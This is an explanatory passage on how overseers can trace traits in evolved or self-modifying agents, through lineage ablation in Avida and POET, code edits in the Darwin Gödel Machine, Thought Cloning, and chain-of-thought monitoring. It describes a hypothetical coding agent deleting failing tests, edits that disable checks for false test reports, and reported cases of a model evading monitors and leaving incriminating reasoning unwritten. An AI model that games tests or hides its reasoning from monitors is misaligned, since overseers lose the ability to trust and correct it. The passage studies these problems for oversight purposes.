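In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude produces particular answers. Kumar and colleagues cite the team's finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the total. The Anthropic team reported that its method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and people still had to interpret the results.

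These tools were built for transformers, the networks behind current language models, and engineers know a transformer's layout in detail. The tools could help with a search that rewrites the code around such a model, but they help much less with a search that invents a new kind of network, which was the case that worried Ecoffet and colleagues.

A program also can't reliably look for a well-organised solution unless researchers can describe one. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (June 2026) leaves out transformers and the networks commonly used for images, because it is still unclear what such a solution would look like in them.

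Interventions are the methods that depend least on architecture. Thompson froze cells, Beer cut a connection, and Kumar and colleagues changed connection strengths. Each needed only a part to alter and a behaviour to observe afterwards. A program can do this to any simulated network, including one with an unfamiliar design, and it can save the state of a run and repeat the test many times. It can then report which parts matter in which situations, which would give a person a starting point for explaining the network. The main drawbacks are that there are many combinations to test and that testing one part at a time can miss small effects.

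Once such a tool exists, a designer might add its results to the selection rule so that the search favours agents people can understand. This would probably help at first, as the connection cost did. But as with a safety score, the search would favour any network that passes, including networks with important workings that the tool doesn't measure. A tool that measured only wiring would have passed a version of Thompson's circuit with a simple diagram, even if the circuit worked mainly through cells that the diagram left out. Here too, the designer needs some tests that the search never uses.

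## Tracing a trait through ancestry, code and written reasoning

An overseer who can't understand an agent's network can still study how the agent evolved. A search can save every ancestor of an agent, every edit to its code and any reasoning it wrote along the way. These records can show which changes a trait depends on. Biologists rarely have such complete records, because most intermediate forms died out and left few fossils.

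### A harmful step that proved necessary

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues traced a trait this way in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using Avida, the successor to Tierra. They started 50 populations from the same 50-instruction program, which could only copy itself. Programs could earn extra processor time by performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processor time by 32, while each of the two easiest operations doubled it.

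EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In one of them, Lenski and colleagues followed the exact line of descent from the starting program to the most common program at the end, and worked out what each mutation did. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful mutations lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent, and may have survived only because helpful ones soon followed. But the mutation at step 110 cut fitness by more than half because it destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest operations. Only two programs ever had this version of the code, yet the next mutation in the line produced EQU.

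To test whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or only happened to precede it, the researchers undid it in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was essential in combination with the one that followed. They then checked the step just before EQU in all 23 populations. That step was harmful in five populations, and undoing it removed EQU in three of those five.

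They also took the first program in each population that performed EQU and replaced its instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. In the population they had traced, that program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU. The program also relied on 22 of those 35 for simpler operations. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 to the original code, and all but one of these were in place before any program performed EQU. The final mutation therefore completed a mechanism whose parts had mostly served other purposes.

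Removing one instruction at a time can miss parts that have a backup. One program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write by hand used 19. Its code was partly redundant, so the test did not reveal every instruction it used.

Knocking out instructions shows what a finished program depends on, but not what the search needed to produce it. To investigate that, Lenski and colleagues changed the rewards. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 new populations evolved it, even though these populations tried more variants on average. When they removed the rewards for just one or two simpler operations, 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent) still evolved EQU, compared with 46 per cent when every operation earned a reward, a difference that may be due to chance.

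EQU therefore depended on some simpler steps, but not on any particular one. If an overseer removes one stepping stone to prevent a trait, the search may well find another route to it.

### Finding the change behind a trait

The same method works on other agents if the search has saved their ancestors. Suppose a coding agent called E sometimes deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. Nobody had seen its ancestors, A to D, do this. Each agent after A made one change:

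- B added a tool that lists a project's files.
- C added a clean-up step that removes any file that stops the project from running.
- D shortened the agent's instructions.
- E doubled the time allowed for each task.

The overseer makes four copies of E, undoes a different change in each, and gives every version the same 100 long tasks.

| Version of E | Tasks in which it deletes a test |
|---|---|
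| Unchanged | 40 |
| Without the file list | 38 |
| Without the clean-up step | 0 |
| Without the shorter instructions | 41 |
| Without the extra time | 0 |

The overseer gives B and C the same 100 short tasks, which C can finish within the old time limit. C deletes tests in 37 of them, and B deletes none. The clean-up step therefore causes the deletions, and the extra time only lets E reach that step on long tasks.

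E was the first agent seen deleting tests, but the change that caused the deletions came two generations earlier. An overseer who read only E's edit would have blamed the time limit. Undoing E's edit would have stopped the deletions on long tasks but not on short ones. It would also have left the clean-up step in C's other descendants. The overseer can find those descendants by searching the archive.

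A version that deletes nothing in 100 tasks could still have a true deletion rate of up to about 3 per cent. If two changes could each cause the deletions, undoing only one would have no visible effect. With four changes, the overseer can test all 16 combinations, but a long lineage, like Thompson's circuit, has too many combinations to test.

A quicker method is to test the ancestor in the middle of the line and keep halving the part that remains. This would find the first EQU program in about seven tests, provided that every later program in the line could also perform EQU. But the search would stop at step 111 and would not show that step 110 was necessary.

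### When agents switch branches

Ancestry is harder to follow in POET, where agents can move between environments. Wang and colleagues drew a family tree of the first 100 environments in one Enhanced POET run, linking each environment to those that mutated from it. The tree has several deep branches, with smaller branches nested inside them.

Earlier simulations of evolution usually produced family trees with a long trunk and a few short twigs at the end, because one kind of program kept replacing all the others. Wang and colleagues regard the nested branches in their tree as a sign of open-endedness. However, their tree records the ancestry of the courses, which differs from that of the agents.

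Arrows on the tree show which agents moved successfully in a single round of transfers. Most moved to a neighbouring, similar course, but some crossed to distant branches. POET attempts transfers every 25 iterations and new courses every 150, so there are about six rounds of transfers for each attempt to create courses. Under the stricter transfer rule, a newcomer replaced a course's agent about 22 per cent of the time. If that rate applied equally to every course and round, the chance that a course would keep its own agent through six rounds would be

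0.78⁶ ≈ 23 per cent.

After 150 iterations, most courses would therefore have an agent that had trained on a different course. A tree of courses can thus be misleading about where an agent trained. In the original POET, for example, the standing walker ended up on the flat course, the root of the tree, after training on one of that course's descendants.

An overseer therefore needs a second record that lists where each agent and its predecessors trained, and for how long. Even with this record, there is no single change to undo, because each training step adjusts the whole network. To test whether training on the stump course mattered, the overseer would have to return to a state saved before the transfer and continue without it, as in a forked run.

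### What a code difference explains

Self-modifying agents leave records more like Avida's. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent in the archive differs from its parent by an edit that a programmer can read and undo. The request that led to the edit is also written in ordinary language, so a reader can learn what the change was meant to do.

The edit changes only the scaffold, and much of the agent's behaviour comes from the language model inside it. If an edit replaces the instruction "repair the program" with "make the tests pass", a reader can understand the change but can't tell from it how often the model will now delete a test. A step that selects among several attempts looks equally harmless, but such a step probably caused most of the lost refusals in the workflow test.

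The request that prompted an edit is also weak evidence of its effect, since an edit meant to stop false test reports may instead disable the check that detects them. An overseer can learn more by running the parent and child agents on the same tasks and storing the results with the edit. This links each code change to a change in behaviour, but only in behaviour that the tasks bring out.

### Training agents to state their plans

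Another approach is to have the agent write down what it intends to do. Sheth and colleagues recommend research on this for open-ended systems. An early example is a method by Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, which trains an agent to imitate a demonstrator's thoughts as well as actions. One part of the network writes a short thought at each step, and another part chooses an action after reading it. Training minimises the sum, over all steps, of

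−α × log P(demonstrator's thought) − log P(demonstrator's action),

where P is the probability that the agent gives to what the demonstrator thought or did. The number α, which was 2 in these experiments, sets how much the thoughts count.

Hu and Clune tested the method in a simulated grid of nine rooms containing doors, keys, balls and boxes. Each mission was a sentence, such as an instruction to fetch a certain object. The demonstrator was a hand-written program, and fixed rules translated its plans into written thoughts such as "open red door to explore". After training on a million demonstrations, the agent solved more new missions than one trained on actions alone. It also did better than a network of nearly the same design that had not learned to imitate the thoughts.

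The thoughts made the agent's behaviour easier to follow. In one mission, it planned to go to a purple box but found a purple ball in the way. It wrote a new plan to remove the ball, did so, and then returned to its original plan.

In the safety test, Hu and Clune used the agent's thoughts to stop dangerous behaviour. If an agent states a plan that breaks a rule, an overseer or a program can halt it before it acts. They report that this prevented unsafe behaviour almost perfectly.

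The conditions were favourable, however. The demonstrator's thoughts came from the plans that produced its actions, so thoughts and actions matched except for a little noise the researchers added. The training did not reward an agent for leaving a plan out. The part that chooses actions also sees the mission and the surroundings, so it does not have to follow the written thought. The result is good evidence that agents can learn to state their plans, but it does not show that those statements would stay accurate under selection for high scores.

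### Trusting written reasoning in late 2026

Many current language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. They learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning, without a demonstrator whose plans are known. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described these passages as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo.

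Later evidence supports their caution. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, mostly when testers told it to.

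The same overview reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The overview still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes results from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases that had no clear meaning. Astra followed instructions to write its reasoning in a particular way in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for Sol.

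Astra can also solve longer mathematics problems than Sol without written reasoning. The institute estimated that the problem length at which each model succeeds half the time is 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

Someone who builds an agent on a hosted model may not see the original reasoning. The institute used the same service as users and received summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80 per cent of these were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Such an incomplete record may omit the step an overseer needs to examine.

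Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

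Written reasoning is still worth keeping, because a stated plan to delete tests is a good reason to stop an agent and investigate. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, and it becomes weaker as monitoring gets less reliable. If 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of them leaves 10 among the runs that looked safe, while one that catches 50 leaves 50.

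A search that removes agents whose reasoning mentions a forbidden plan will favour agents that follow the plan without writing it down. An overseer should therefore compare each agent's written reasoning with a separate log of its actions.

### Whether open-ended runs can be reproduced

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace and reproduce. They say it is difficult to recreate such a system's state at a given time because the system has no explicit training objective and because its internal states and feedback from the environment are hard to recover. They add that small changes can spread through a run, so an experimenter who alters the starting conditions cannot easily tell what caused a later difference.

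A computer can repeat a search for novelty, which has no objective, as exactly as a search for a high score if it uses the same program, starting conditions and random seed. Exact repetition can still fail when many processors finish their work in a different order, as they might in an Enhanced POET run. Saved states let the overseer examine the original agents without running the search again.

Part of the claim also combines two different problems, evolving an image and tracing how it arose. Sheth and colleagues cite the difficulty of evolving recognisable images on Picbreeder. But the skull image's ancestors are known, so people can trace how it arose even though they can't readily breed it again.

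The worry about small changes applies mainly to experiments that rerun the search. When researchers undo a mutation in a finished program, as the Avida researchers did, the change has no later generations to spread through. But an overseer who wants to know whether a trait would have evolved under different rewards has to rerun the search. A single rerun is weak evidence, so the overseer needs many, like the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU, which can give a clear answer.

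The claim is much stronger for agents built on hosted language models. An operator can store every version of the scaffold, but the company that runs the model may change or withdraw it. An old scaffold tested with a newer version of the model is a different agent. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from versions released after launch, and may differ from the scores it first published.

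Random sampling also makes a search hard to repeat exactly. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, and the seed stored with a search may not control the choices made on the model provider's computers. If each response independently had a 99 per cent chance of matching the original, the chance of 500 matches in a row would be less than 1 per cent.

Operators can save every response and replay the run exactly, but a replay shows only what happened. If the overseer undoes an edit from the tenth generation, the agent will soon send the model a prompt that wasn't in the original run, and no saved response will fit it. The same problem arises if the agent used websites or exchanged messages with people, because a log doesn't show how they would have responded to a different message.

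An operator who expects to need such experiments can use a model whose weights they store themselves, and replace websites and people with simulations that they can save and restart. This makes the search easier to investigate, but the model may be less capable and the simulated people may behave less realistically than real ones. Without this setup, the operator can compare many new runs with and without the change, but cannot rerun the original run with only that change undone.
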